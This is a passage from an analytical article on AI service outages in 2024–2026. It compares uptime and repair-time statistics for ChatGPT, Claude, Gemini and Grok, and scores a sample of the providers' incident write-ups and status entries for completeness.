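The providers' own uptime figures suggest a smaller gap. In September 2026, Notebookcheck reported 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, which means claude.ai had about 1.7 times as much downtime. In February, by comparison, Anthropic had 2.4 times as many incidents as OpenAI and 3.5 times as many incident hours. The periods differ, and the companies may calculate uptime differently, so none of these ratios is definitive.

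### Why average repair times mislead

Mean time to repair, or MTTR, comes from manufacturing. Dark Reading's *Why mean time to repair no longer serves* explains that it originally measured how long fixing a broken part or machine took. Machines wear out in fairly predictable ways, so an average is useful. Software incidents vary much more, with most ending within a few hours and a few lasting for days.

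ITOps Times reports that in 2021 Verica rejected MTTR as a reliable measure because a few very long incidents distort the mean. *Tales from the VOID* (Nash, 2022) makes the same argument using nearly 2,000 reports.

For February 2026, IsDown gives an average incident length of 307 minutes for Anthropic and 209 for OpenAI. Anthropic's longest incident lasted more than 159 hours but involved only intermittent errors in Claude's skills features. OpenAI's longest, a problem with image generation, lasted more than 20 hours. Without these two incidents, the averages are about 137 minutes for Anthropic and 164 for OpenAI, so Anthropic's is the lower of the two.

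The 2025 study of AI services has the same problem, as the choice between mean and median changes which API looks quicker to recover:

| Service | Mean repair time | Median repair time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 2.56 hours | 1.23 hours |
| Anthropic API | 2.81 hours | 0.77 hours |
| ChatGPT | 3.64 hours | 1.32 hours |
| Claude | 3.16 hours | 0.93 hours |

The difference between the two APIs' means is too small to tell readers anything. Suppose repair times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for data with many small values and a few huge ones. If the mean is r times the median and there are n incidents, then

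standard error ÷ mean = √((r² − 1) / n)

For Anthropic's API, r is about 3.65 and n is 80, so the standard error is about 39% of the mean, or 1.1 hours, which is much larger than the 15-minute gap between the two companies. For a provider with 20 such incidents a month, the standard error would be 78% of the mean, so its monthly average could halve without any real improvement.

A few incidents can also account for most of the total repair time. About 7.7% of the failures at Anthropic's services lasted more than a day, and the mean duration was 2.70 hours, so those failures must have made up at least two-thirds of the total.

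The median is less sensitive to extreme cases, but it still measures how long a company kept its entries open. In the 2025 study, "repair time" runs from the first notice to the closing one and includes the time engineers spend checking whether a fix has worked. For ChatGPT, this checking made up 68% of the total. Chu and colleagues think such figures show that fixes are slow to deploy, but some of the time is surely just caution. In *User may experience errors in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported a mitigation and then kept the entry open for more than four and a half hours. A provider could greatly shorten its measured repair time by closing entries as soon as errors fell, but customers would then get more premature announcements like OpenAI's on 25 July 2026.

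A long incident is not necessarily a severe one. Silicon UK's *Verica announces the second annual Verica Open Incident Database VOID report* quotes Courtney Nash, the VOID's creator, who found no relationship between an incident's length and its severity. Companies label severity differently, which could hide a relationship, but examples that support the claim are easy to find. Google's only Gemini incident in February 2026 lasted over 86 hours, during which some users couldn't see their conversation history. OpenAI's outage on 12 February was at its worst for only five minutes, but successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% in that time.

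### How a sample of reports scores

Word counts and labels don't show whether a report answers the questions that readers have. The next table applies six of those questions to a small sample:

- **Eleven OpenAI write-ups.** They cover the outages of 11 and 26 December 2024, 10 June and 9 July 2025, and 3, 10 and 12 February, 4 March, 20 April, 23 July and 25 July 2026.
- **Four ordinary OpenAI status entries** from January to April 2026.
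- **Eight Claude status entries** from 2026, dated 11, 23 and 25 February (two), 11 March, 28 April, 24 August and 29 September.
- **One Gemini entry and one Grok notice.** The Gemini entry is the February one, scored from IsDown's summary. The Grok notice is the one xAI posted on 3 September 2026.

Each number shows how many of the documents answer the question, even briefly.

| What the document states | OpenAI write-ups, 2024–25 (4) | OpenAI write-ups, 2026 (7) | OpenAI entries (4) | Claude entries (8) | Gemini entry (1) | Grok notice (1) |
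|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the impact lasted | 4 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Error rate | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How the failure happened | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Why tests or alarms missed it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Due date for unfinished work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice to customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This sample is not random and can't be used to rank the companies. It leaves out several of OpenAI's write-ups, including those of the outages on 3 June and 14 July 2026, and OpenAI's account of its missing audit logs, which did advise customers. Google's long report on its London outage would score much better than one Gemini entry, and xAI's single notice is too little to generalize from.

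The scoring is also generous. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) counts as explaining the failure because it describes a faulty code change on a cluster that was meant for low-priority work but also ran some live models. It doesn't explain what was wrong with the code. The Gemini entry gets the same credit for mentioning a background process that made conversation data go missing.

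OpenAI's write-ups and Claude's status entries are different kinds of document, so it is fairer to compare the two companies' ordinary entries. OpenAI's are slightly worse. *Elevated error rates for ChatGPT users* (2026) has three stock sentences, posted in about an hour, and *ChatGPT users may encounter issues in conversation* (2026) has two, posted nine minutes apart. On 10 February, OpenAI announced that it had identified the root cause of an incident but did not name the cause in the entry.

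Anthropic's entries vary more. The closing notice of the April entry *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) gives the exact period of the errors, 13:22 to 13:39 UTC, so a developer has only 17 minutes of logs to check. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) gives only the recovery time, and the February entry, also titled *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026), gives neither a start nor an end time.

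Two of the Claude entries were unusually informative. On 11 March, Anthropic explained that a database had slowed after maintenance, and on 29 September it warned users not to sign out. Only two of the remaining six entries give the length of the impact, and none includes an answer to any of the other questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in what they publish after the status page entry. OpenAI published write-ups for at least three of the 23 incidents it posted in February 2026. Anthropic has mostly kept its long postmortems for faults that made Claude's answers worse, so customers affected by an ordinary outage may never get more than that entry.

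### OpenAI's standard format

All seven of OpenAI's 2026 write-ups in the sample have the same structure. Each begins with a summary that includes times, then covers the impact, the cause and what engineers did, and ends with a list of improvements and, in all but one case, an apology. This fixed format helps readers find information and probably explains why all seven include the length of the impact and some account of the failure. The format is also brief. The write-up for 25 July 2026 has about 400 words, while the one for 11 December 2024 has more than 1,000.

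Only one of the seven reports, on OpenAI's outage of 12 February, gives a figure for how many requests failed. The omissions are probably deliberate, because some of the other reports mention measurements without giving them. OpenAI wrote that "overall API success rates temporarily dropped" after the March outage, and that ChatGPT's availability had dropped after the April one.

Two of the four earlier write-ups included error rates, compared with one of the seven later ones, so OpenAI may have become less open about these rates. But eleven write-ups are too few to be sure. If the three with error rates were scattered at random among the eleven, at least two would fall among the first four about 28% of the time.

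None of the eleven write-ups gives a due date for unfinished work. OpenAI listed completed and unfinished actions separately in its two write-ups from 2025, but in none of its seven from 2026. In its write-up of the 12 February outage, it included an item beginning "Initiated work" in a list of changes it said it had already made.

The seven write-ups also explain very little about why nobody caught the faults sooner. Only the one for 3 February was counted as giving an explanation, and a stricter rule would exclude it too, because OpenAI blamed "an unexpected behavior difference" between its test and production systems without describing the difference.

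None of the eleven write-ups includes advice to customers, and sometimes there was none to give. But four of the 2026 outages involved retries. Repeated requests added to the load on 3 and 12 February and 20 April, and on 10 February engineers turned off some retries to keep them from worsening an overload. OpenAI's own apps probably sent many of those requests, but developers' programs retry too, so OpenAI could have told developers to wait longer between attempts, as Microsoft did after its Swedish outage.
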